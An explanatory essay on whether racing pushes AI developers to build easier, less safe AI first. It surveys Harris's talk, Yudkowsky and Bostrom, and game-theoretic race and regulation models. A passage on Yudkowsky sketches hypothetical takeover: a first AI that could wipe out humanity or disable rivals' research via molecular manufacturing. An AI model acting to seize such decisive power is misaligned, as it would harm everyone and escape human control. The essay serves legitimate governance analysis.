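# Racing to Build AI: Does Competition Put the Easiest Technology First?

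## The argument and what it assumes

The easiest-first claim is that companies and governments will build the easiest kind of artificial intelligence (AI) first, even where a harder design would be better or safer, when they believe they are racing for a prize that goes almost wholly to the winner. If the claim is true, a safer kind of AI will be built only if somebody knows how to build it and can take the extra time to do so while rivals work on something quicker.

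A more familiar worry is that racing makes developers careless. For example, a company might cut its testing of a new system from six months to two while keeping the same technology. Racing could also change what a company builds, if it drops a design its engineers can inspect because one they cannot inspect will be ready a year sooner. Evidence that developers cut testing under pressure does not show that they switch designs.

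### Harris's argument

The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris made the argument in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016), a talk at TEDSummit in June 2016. The talk was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people across most kinds of thinking. Late in the talk, Harris discussed a reassurance he attributed to AI researchers, that superintelligent machines will share human values because engineers will graft them onto human brains, as extensions of ourselves.

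Harris replied that people usually want to be sure a technology is safe before they put it inside their heads. His deeper objection was that building superintelligent AI on its own is probably easier than building it and also completing the neuroscience that would let people join their minds to it. He argued that the companies and governments doing the work will probably see themselves as racing everyone else, and that whoever wins that race wins the world, provided they don't destroy it straight afterwards. So he thought it likely that "whatever is easier to do will get done first".

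The passage lasts about a minute, and Harris offered no data or model in support of it. Written out, with the safety comparison made general, it comes to this:

1. The companies and governments that build AI believe they are racing.
2. Winning is worth nearly everything, and coming second is worth little.
3. The options open to them differ in difficulty.
4. The easier option is the less safe one.

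Therefore they will build the easier and less safe option first.

A race is a contest in which reaching a goal before rivals is worth more than reaching it after them, as when two drug companies want the same patent. Harris's argument requires only that developers believe they are in a race, because a developer that wrongly thinks a rival is close behind has the same reason to hurry as one that is right.

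In a winner-take-all race, the prize goes wholly or almost wholly to whoever finishes first, as when a patent bars the slower drug company from selling at all. Harris called superintelligence a "winner-take-all scenario" and equated a six-month lead with 500,000 years of progress. He was describing something close to a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A state would have such an advantage if it could disable every other state's weapons before anyone responded.

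AI researchers use the term "safety tax" for the added difficulty of making a system less dangerous, whether that means extra time, extra money or lost performance. If a developer holds back a finished system for three months of testing, the tax is three months. In Harris's example, the tax is the time needed to work out all the missing neuroscience, which could take decades.

Harris only partly committed himself to the claim that the easier option is less safe. He granted that joining AI to the brain "may in fact be" the safest path, as its supporters think, but didn't pursue the point. The claim is contestable, and if it is false, racing does no harm in this way, because the racers are hurrying towards the safer option.

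### What the argument leaves unsaid

The conclusion does not follow from those four premises alone. Harris also needs the following:

5. The actors can tell in advance which option is easier.
6. No actor can pursue both options at once.
7. No common rule binds all the actors.

Researchers have a poor record of judging difficulty in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), gives the example of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded AI research. Its proposers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and they expected ten people to make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months. Competitors who misjudge difficulty that badly may all pursue the harder technology by mistake. More likely, they will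 pursue several different technologies, and which one comes first will depend partly on luck.

The assumption that nobody can pursue both an easier project and a harder one is doubtful for the richest actors. A large company or a state can fund both at once. It will probably finish the easier one first, and must then decide whether to use it or wait until the harder one is ready. Competition may well affect whether it waits, but it will not have had to abandon the harder project.

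A common rule would matter most because, without one, the harder option comes first only if every developer avoids the easier one. If ten developers choose independently and each has a 10% chance of taking the easier route, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Yudkowsky, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, sorts ways of reducing risk by whether they need cooperation from everyone, a majority, or only one well-funded group. He calls those that need everyone unworkable, and he thinks that halting a technology usually needs everyone, whereas a single group can often speed up a technology it likes.

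Harris saw nothing that would hold back the improvement of AI in general, but he called for something like a Manhattan Project (the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb) to work out how to avoid an arms race. Rivals can also compete in a way that doesn't involve choosing a design. Davey (2016) notes in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, that a government that fears losing could attack whoever is about to finish.

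### A trivial reading and a substantive one

People built rowing boats before steamships, but not because they were racing. Easy things usually come first because they take less time and need fewer other things to exist already. If "whatever is easier to do will get done first" means only this, it is mostly true, but it doesn't depend on competition.

On the substantive reading, the race leads actors to build the easier option first because rivals are close, when they would have started with the harder one if they had no rivals. Unless this reading is correct, there is no reason to think that slowing the race or reducing the prize would change which AI gets built.

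Harris's example is awkward because his harder option contains the easier one. Joining a superintelligence to human brains requires both the superintelligence and a great deal of neuroscience. Unless the neuroscience is finished first, developers will have the standalone system, or something close to it, before the combined one, whether or not anybody is racing. A race could change whether they wait for the neuroscience. An unhurried developer might leave the AI switched off, or keep it small, for the years this takes, but one with a rival six months behind probably would not. Most of his conclusion is therefore trivial, and the smaller substantive part concerns developers' patience more than their choice of project. Comparing two designs that share few components would be a better test of his argument.

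Some invented numbers show what the substantive reading requires in such a case. A developer can build an easier design, which has a 70% chance of turning out safely, or a harder one with a 95% chance. Count the full prize as 1 and a disaster as 0. Now add a rival that is building the easier design. If the developer does the same, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If the developer goes for the harder design, its chance of finishing first drops to 25%. The value of a choice is

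*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × 0.7 × *L*

where *p* is the developer's chance of finishing first, *s* is the chance that its own design is safe, 0.7 is the chance that the rival's is, and *L* is what second place is worth as a share of first place.

| Situation | Value of the easier design | Value of the harder design |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| A rival, and second place is worth nothing | 0.35 | 0.24 |
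| A rival, and second place is worth 80% of first | 0.63 | 0.66 |

A developer working alone picks the harder design, but switches to the easier one when it has a rival and the winner takes everything, as the substantive claim predicts. If second place is worth more than about 64% of first, the developer keeps the harder design even with the same rival. So competition alone isn't enough to cause the switch, which also depends heavily on how unequal the prizes are, or how unequal the racers think they are. The same calculations also support the trivial reading, because if both designs are equally safe, even a lone developer picks the easier one to finish sooner.

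### Earlier versions

Harris combined two ideas from earlier writers, one about the order in which technologies arrive and one about how racing affects safety.

The idea about order appears in a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). He imagines someone who is nervous about AI and would rather see researchers scan human brains into computers, neuron by neuron, and slowly upgrade those people until they are superintelligent. He answers that this plan is too demanding, because by the time anyone could scan and run a brain, computing power would far exceed what AI needs, and the science of the mind would probably exceed it too. He compares the plan to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, when building the aircraft from scratch would be easier. This is very close to Harris's reply about grafting AI onto brains, except that it does not depend on a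 race. Yudkowsky is carefully arguing for the trivial reading in one case.

Yudkowsky makes the point more briefly and with more hedging in the published chapter. He writes that enhancing humans is not necessarily safer or easier than building AI, and that if one technology is much easier than the other, people may be unable to reverse the order in which they would naturally arrive. He does think people have some influence over that order, and he recommends asking which technologies one would like to see before which others, within the limits of what anyone can realistically speed up or slow down.

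He also gives reasons to expect easier technologies to be more dangerous. Weapons tend to need less sophistication than defences against them, and he notes that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests. He worried that AI researchers were perfecting powerful techniques, such as neural networks, that reach decisions in ways their users cannot see. In the bad outcome he describes, the field has a full set of mature methods for building unsafe AI and would have to redo three decades of work to build safe AI. These are plausibility arguments, and it is not hard to think of technologies where the simpler version is also safer.

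Yudkowsky's account of the prize is more detailed than Harris's. He calls it a first-mover effect, and he assumes that the first AI to pass some threshold could wipe out humanity if it were hostile, or stop any later hostile AI if it were friendly. In one of his scenarios, an AI solves protein folding three days before its nearest rival and acquires molecular manufacturing six hours before it, and those six hours are enough to disable the rival's research. He concluded that somebody has to get safe AI right on the first attempt, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard. This is also a race, but the lesson he drew was that careful people should start early.

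*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; a version appeared as an article in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first AI, each with an incentive to finish first by skimping on precautions if need be. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 28*, he argues that when several projects are close to success and the first will gain a great deal, all sides may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Both works make the claim about caution, because what the teams vary is how careful they are. A team can drop all its precautions without changing the kind of system it is building.

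In the same chapter, Bostrom discussed the order of technologies in terms of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. His main test case was whole brain emulation, the scanning of brains into software, which Yudkowsky had thought too hard to come first. According to the companion guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence. Society would then face a second transition, from emulations to AI, and he found the total effect unclear. Harris reasoned that the tightness of the race affects the order of technologies, but one consideration in Bostrom's analysis implies that the order could also affect the race. Emulations might extend the lead of whichever group developed them, so that it could go on to build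 AI with little disturbance from others.

Yudkowsky has since grown more hopeful about the biological route. In 2006 he did not expect human enhancement to arrive in time to matter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares judge it a real possibility after talking to biotechnology researchers. They think enhanced scientists might learn to catch their own errors. This does not make enhancement quicker to achieve than AI, but someone who agrees with Harris about the order in which the technologies will arrive can still prefer the reverse order.

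### What evidence could separate the readings

If the easier kind of AI did come first, that wouldn't show that competition was the reason, because it could have come first simply by being easier. To find out whether competition matters, we would need to compare how developers make the same choice with and without a rival.

Some real cases come close to showing what the same developer would do with and without a competitor. A developer working on a harder design might switch to an easier one after learning that a competitor is nearly finished. Another might return to the harder design after its competitor drops out. Internal records would help if they showed managers giving a rival's progress as their reason, though people also cite rivals to justify what they already wanted to do. Experimenters can do better by assigning some participants to compete and others to work alone, while giving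 both groups the same options.

The substantive reading would be less plausible if developers without rivals chose the easier option just as often, if racers regularly chose the harder option because it promised a bigger lead, or if the money that a race attracts paid for harder projects that no one would otherwise have funded.

The historical record is difficult to use for two reasons. First, people tend to call a technology easier because it came first, which makes it impossible to disprove the claim that competition puts the easiest technology first. The ranking has to come from estimates of cost and time that people made before anyone had finished. Second, a technology that suddenly looks achievable attracts competitors, so races and easy technologies will occur together even if no competitor ever gave up a harder design. To rule that out, an investigator needs to show that a harder option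 was available and that the same developer would have taken it if no rival had been close.

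## Models of how much caution racers give up

In nearly all mathematical models of AI races, the racers choose only how careful to be, so the models are only indirectly relevant to the claim that competition puts the easiest technology first. They can show the conditions under which cutting corners would benefit a racer, but not how real developers behave.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

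Much of the later work builds on the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

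Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and another has 0.6, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.3. The weaker team can win by choosing any safety level below 0.3, but the risk of disaster is then more than 70%.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity here measures how close the race is to winner-take-all, so it can be high even between teams that don't hate each other. For example, a company has high enmity if it would go bankrupt when a competitor finished first.

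The higher the maximum skill, μ, the less skipping precautions helps a team. Taking every precaution always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, that point is a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, and the most skilled team usually wins. If μ is 1, the point is the whole gap. As μ approaches 0, the teams end up taking no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues predict what the teams will do by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. They start with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. This is plausible because AI groups know what staff and money they have, but not how hard the problem is or which routes lead to a solution. All the teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*.

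Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning instead of losing gains it *es*. The expected gain is ε*es*/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

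While the gain exceeds the loss, every team keeps cutting. They stop when the two are equal, which happens at

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at total safety if that fraction is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both settle at a safety of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, when both could have had 0.5 by staying fully safe. A lone team would choose total safety, since precautions cost it nothing except its place in the race.

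### Why information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues repeat the calculation for teams that know their own capability but nobody else's, and again for teams that know everyone's. Putting μ = 1 into their three formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
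| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing. When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which for two teams at full enmity is *x*/2. Even the strongest possible team then chooses at most 0.5, the level chosen by teams that know nothing. A weak team knows it will probably lose, and extra risk matters to it only if it wins, so it drops most of its precautions. That brings its score closer to those of stronger teams, which then have to cut precautions too to stay ahead.

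When all the teams know all the capabilities, only the top two teams matter, along with the gap between their capabilities, Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up must choose a safety below *s* − Δ. If it goes just below that level, it expects a payoff of about *s* − Δ, and if it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety of exactly Δ/*e*, or total safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with an advantage of 0.2 chooses a safety of only 0.2. The advantage averages a third with two teams, which is why the risk is 67%, and a sixth with five.

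Lower enmity helps a leader with a clear advantage. At *e* = 0.5, a leader ahead by at least half a point can be totally safe, and with two teams, one has such a lead a quarter of the time. Teams that know only their own capability are never totally safe, because none can be sure it has that lead. This is why two teams run a 42% risk with full information and a 56% risk with partial information.

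The comparison changes again if skill matters more. At μ = 4 and full enmity, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, about 8% when each knows only its own, and about 23% when each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. With full information, two strong teams will also take risks if they are close in capability.

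Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and trust would help lower enmity. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the model that AI companies should keep their progress secret.

### Which assumptions matter most

Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams, which usually lowers the risk. But having fewer teams can raise the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to skimp on safety.

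They see little prospect of changing μ directly, since the technology largely fixes it. They suggest steering research towards technical approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. This is the closest the paper comes to the easiest-first claim. But teams in the model cannot choose their own μ, so the model does not show whether racers would take the safer path or avoid it.

Using *c* − *s* as a team's score means assuming that every precaution slows the team down. Some precautions probably don't, since testing can reveal faults that would have delayed the product anyway, and customers may refuse to buy a system that behaves unpredictably. If total safety lowers a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, the effect is the same as doubling μ. For two teams at full enmity that know each other's capability, the risk falls from 67% to 42%. If precautions made a team faster,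 every team would choose total safety. Models of this kind can't determine how much safety and speed really conflict, because that depends on the engineering.

The level of caution also depends on who a disaster harms. In this model everyone gets 0, whoever caused it. If a disaster harmed only the team responsible, and the others still got the value of second place, an ignorant team would choose a safety of μ/*n* + 1 − *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. For five teams at *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and the risk would fall from 60% to 30%. Losing is more attractive when the winner's mistakes can't hurt you, so teams have less reason to fight for first place. At full enmity the change makes no difference, because second place is worth nothing in either case.

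### Imitation and the length of the race

The teams in that model calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, which studies populations of players who tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something at random. This may be closer to how bad practices spread through an industry.

Their race takes *W* development steps. At each step a player can act safely, which has a cost, or unsafely, which has no cost and makes it *v* times as fast. The players share a small benefit at each step, and whoever completes the last step takes a large prize *B*. A player that always acts unsafely faces a probability *p* of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. At each step, an unsafe player also has some chance of being exposed and earning nothing for that step.

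Han and colleagues gave the players three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy the opponent's last move. They found that the results depend heavily on how long the race is.

In a short race the final prize dwarfs everything else. With their numbers, a prize of 10,000 over 100 steps is worth 100 a step, while the ordinary benefit is 4. Two safe players finish together and split the prize, which gives each of them *B*/2*W* per step. Two unsafe players finish *v* times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so each expects (1 − *p*)*vB*/2*W*. Both players are therefore better off being safe if

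*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

But an unsafe player that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. To see which habit will spread, compare how the two strategies do against an opponent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The safe player gets half the prize in one case and nothing in the other. The unsafe player gets all of it in one case and half in the other, subject to its greater speed and the risk of a setback. Safety spreads only if

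*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where players would all do better if everyone were safe, but the population drifts towards being unsafe. Regulation helps in this zone. Above 78% it is unnecessary, because the danger alone keeps players careful. Below 33%, Han and colleagues think regulation does harm, because players gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks.

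Letting players copy an opponent does not move these boundaries. The chance of exposure hardly matters either, since an exposed player loses one step's earnings and can still win the prize.

In a long race, exposure matters much more. With a million steps, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a step, so players care mostly about their regular earnings. Suppose safety lowers a player's earnings by 1 a step and the chance of exposure is 50%. Two safe players earn 1 each per step, and two unsafe players earn 1.5 each if they avoid a setback. Safety spreads anyway, because an exposed unsafe player loses the whole benefit to its safe rival. If the risk of a setback is below a third, the players end up more cautious than is good for them, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk.

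This recommendation depends on who bears the harm. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average benefit to the players, which leaves out people outside the race. They report that the short-race boundaries still hold when a setback also hurts other racers. A 30% chance of losing its profits may be a good bet for a company that could finish much sooner, but a terrible one for the public if the setback were a disaster of the kind Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. The argument against regulation is more convincing for product failures where the harm falls on the company.

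In the original model, any player can meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) changed this in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Placing players on a grid, where each met only its neighbours, made almost no difference. But in networks where a few players have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour became much rarer in both short and long races. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by targeting a small number of well-connected players. However, their simulations had at least 100 players, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to a race among a handful of frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached).

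### Promising to share the prize

If high enmity makes races dangerous, the racers could agree in advance to make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise, before they know which of them will earn extreme profits, to give a large share of any such profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to the Armstrong model to see how it would affect safety.

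They describe a clause with two numbers. The pledge τ (tau) is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. The donation enmity *d* measures how much the companies dislike seeing money go to the chosen causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies the enmity between the companies by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

and everything else about their decision stays the same. Take two companies at full enmity that know each other's capability, with μ = 1. If they pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well (*d* = 0.2), enmity drops from 1 to about 0.56 and the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%. If they pledge everything, enmity drops to zero and both choose total safety, because neither has anything to gain by beating the other.

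Without the clause, each of these two companies expects a payoff of one-sixth, since it wins half the time and its AI then works a third of the time. If it signs away the whole prize, its expected payoff is 1 − *d*, so it gains by signing unless it regards the donations as at least 83% as bad as a disaster. In a milder race with μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the threshold is about 40%. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous.

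A company in the lead may still want to join. At full enmity and without a clause, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can choose a safety of at most 0.2 and stay ahead. If it pledges 83% of the prize to causes with *d* = 0.2, it can be totally safe and still stay ahead, and its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.83. A leader far enough ahead to be totally safe already gains nothing by joining.

Bova and colleagues avoid the problem of free riders by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. The arrangement therefore still needs universal cooperation, and a single company can block it by refusing. They also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep its profits. This seems to be the clause's main weakness, because the prospect of a decisive advantage is what makes the race dangerous, and a winner with that advantage would be the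 hardest to hold to its promise.

The clause also depends on the winner being able to divide the prize. Bova and colleagues allow that the prize might be market share or economic power instead of money. A share of a rival's profits will do little to reassure a government that fears living under that rival's military dominance.

### Leaders and laggards in races between states

Armstrong's race consists of a single decision, so nobody can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that unfolds over time. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or sometimes use a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely both to win the race and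 to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise the winner loses nothing and the other state loses *e*, which is always less than 1. So each state would rather lose the race than have a disaster, but it may still risk one.

Whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one depends on enmity and on the laggard's ability. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or not very hostile, holds back unless it catches up, so the danger rises as the gap narrows. But a hostile laggard that is only slightly behind has a reason to gamble at once, because if it waits, the leader will probably master the technology first. If it catches up, it can be more careful, and the danger falls. In the Armstrong model with full information, by contrast, a smaller gap always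 means less safety (unless the leader is already totally safe). The results differ because the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can make the technology safer in a later period.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version available to a state has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states hold off while the race is uneven and use a weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17%, both use the most powerful version at every stage. Cutting that version's risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start using it.

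Further safety improvements eventually outweigh this effect, and they do so sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states are already inclined to use the dangerous version and making it safer changes their behaviour less. For the same reason, the effect doesn't seem a good argument against safety research in the kind of race Harris described.

Information also seems to have a different effect in races between states. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) compared races in which states know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues found less risk when states know everyone's capabilities than when they know only their own, except in highly decisive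 races, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

In the Armstrong model, the racer with the highest score always wins, which makes the race as decisive as possible. This probably explains part of why its results are less favorable to openness. Mistaken beliefs also do damage. The 2024 journal version cites earlier work on states that overestimate a rival and therefore put too much effort into performance.

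States might also share knowledge deliberately. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and checks that they are not diverting it to weapons. The bargain can hold without outside enforcement as long as each side does better by keeping to it. When the rewards of winning are high, however, it works only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. A plausible reason is that a laggard close behind has too good a chance of winning to accept the bargain, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

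A state might pause even without a bargain. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a frontrunner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium, and pausing can be in a state's own interest if a catastrophe would be bad enough. The benefit of racing depends on how predictable the contest is. Suppose two states are level and one pauses. Under the paper's formula, racing could raise the other's chance of winning from 50% to 73% if technological uncertainty is low, but only to about 52% if uncertainty is ten times higher. A state that knows its gain would be that small has much less reason to risk a catastrophe.

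### How many rivals, and whose mistakes count

In the Armstrong model, more teams usually mean more danger. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found instead that one developer is safest, two are the most dangerous, and adding further competitors makes developers somewhat less reckless.

The players in this model could be companies or states. Each decides how tightly to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe that reduces every player's payoff by 1. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete and one of them wins a prize. A number α (alpha) measures how decisive a technical advantage is in that contest.

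Unlike in the Armstrong model, every player ends up with a working product, so the loosest restrictions anywhere determine the danger to everyone. A player that is stricter than its rivals makes nobody safer and is less likely to win, so it relaxes its restrictions to match theirs. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and how strict that level can be depends only on the player that values winning most. Polborn notes that having no restrictions is always an equilibrium too, because no player can reduce the danger by being strict alone.

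The number of competitors affects caution by changing what a player gains and loses from loosening its restrictions a little. In the Armstrong model with no information, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The expected loss from the cut shrinks as teams join, because a team's own safety matters only if it wins, and winning becomes less likely. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens beyond the common level endangers everyone whether or not it wins, so that loss remains. The gain shrinks instead, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many players. With *N* players, the gain is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

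Polborn limits the finding that two players are the worst case to situations where the prize is fairly small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. Rearranging his equilibrium condition shows that the prize must be worth no more to the keenest player than avoiding the catastrophe, which in Armstrong's terms means enmity no higher than 0.5. If a player thinks losing is almost as bad as a catastrophe, three competitors can be more dangerous than two. Harris's racers might well think this, because they believe that the winner gets the world.

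A small prize does not guarantee safety either. Polborn shows that however little the players value winning, they will all abandon their restrictions if a technical advantage is decisive enough. Even a tiny prize can be worth pursuing when loosening restrictions slightly is almost sure to win it.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts some of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does. In this model, more rivals do make things worse. The companies race to be first, whereas the players in Polborn's earlier model all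 bring a product to the contest.

Once the number of companies passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for them, but they keep racing. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a disaster would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how executives can warn that AI might be catastrophic while spending billions to build it, although we would expect to hear the same explanation from executives who did not believe their own warnings.

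Giving each company more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on the same critical number of companies. Below that number, extra resources can reduce the risk because some of them go to safety, but above it they can increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore help in a crowded market and do harm in a concentrated one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes make the race safer by credibly committing to go slowly, since its rivals then slow down too. A cautious public project can have a similar effect.

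Treating safety as a share of a company's budget is still a simplification, because some safety knowledge comes only with time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals deciding when to move, with safety improving at the same fixed rate for both. The paper lists this as a limitation and suggests letting the rivals choose how much to invest in safety research. A rival could then become safer without waiting longer, and the two could pose different risks.

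That difference matters if the careful player leads and the careless one follows. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower can cause a global catastrophe on its own once its AI is capable enough, so the leader cannot remove the danger by slowing down alone. The main scenario assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both, perhaps by intervening to stop the other. Without that assumption, a leader that took every precaution and won the race could still suffer a catastrophe caused by the other country.

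## Models of which project a racing firm chooses

Economists have modelled how competition affects the choice between research projects, usually with drug companies or other commercial firms in mind. These models test the easiest-first claim more directly than models of caution do, because the firms in them choose what to work on. But the projects differ only in difficulty and value, and a harder project is not necessarily safer.

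### Two ways competition distorts the choice

Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue in *The direction of innovation* that firms choose the wrong projects for two reasons. They race to finish easy projects when harder ones would be more valuable, and they take on difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value.

The race for easy projects is close to what Harris described. The other distortion can push firms toward harder projects. Suppose a simple change to a factory process would save an industry £10 million, but rivals could copy it at once and leave its inventor with £1 million. A patented machine would take twice as long to develop and save only £8 million, but its inventor would keep £6 million. A firm choosing between them will probably develop the machine, even though the simple change is quicker and more useful. For the same reason, an AI company might develop a giant model that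 few rivals can afford to copy rather than a cheap technique that anyone could use.

In Bryan and Lemus's theory, whether competing firms choose projects that are too easy depends on how much easier one project is than another and how well firms can protect each kind of invention from copying.

### What a race adds to ordinary ease

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, isolate the effect of racing by assuming that firms keep the full value of whatever they invent. In their model, *N* identical firms divide their effort between a hard project and an easy one. A firm working only on the hard project finishes it at a rate of λ<sub>H</sub> per year, and one working only on the easy project finishes it at the higher rate λ<sub>E</sub>. The first firm to finish gets *v*<sub>H</sub> for the hard project or the smaller amount *v*<sub>E</sub> for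 the easy one. All the firms can then work on the remaining project, which is now worth less because the two are partial substitutes.

In their example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment is worth 6, but each loses half its value if the other already exists. Developing the vaccine first gives a total of 10 + 3 = 13, and developing the treatment first gives 6 + 5 = 11. If waiting had no downside, the vaccine should come first.

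Waiting does have a cost, which the model represents with a discount rate *r*, the percentage by which a reward loses value for each year of delay. Let *P*<sub>H</sub> be the value of finishing the hard project first, including the discounted value of finishing the easy one later, and let *P*<sub>E</sub> be the same for the reverse order. The efficient choice is to start with the hard project if

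*D* = λ<sub>H</sub>*P*<sub>H</sub> × (*r* + *N*λ<sub>E</sub>)/(*r* + *N*λ<sub>H</sub>) − λ<sub>E</sub>*P*<sub>E</sub>

is at least zero. A firm with no rivals applies the same test to itself. It may well start with the easy project, but only when the extra speed is worth more than what it gives up. This is the trivial reading of the easiest-first claim.

Now suppose there are several firms and all of them are working on the hard project. None will want to switch if

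*D* ≥ (*N* − 1)(λ<sub>E</sub>*v*<sub>E</sub> − λ<sub>H</sub>*v*<sub>H</sub>)

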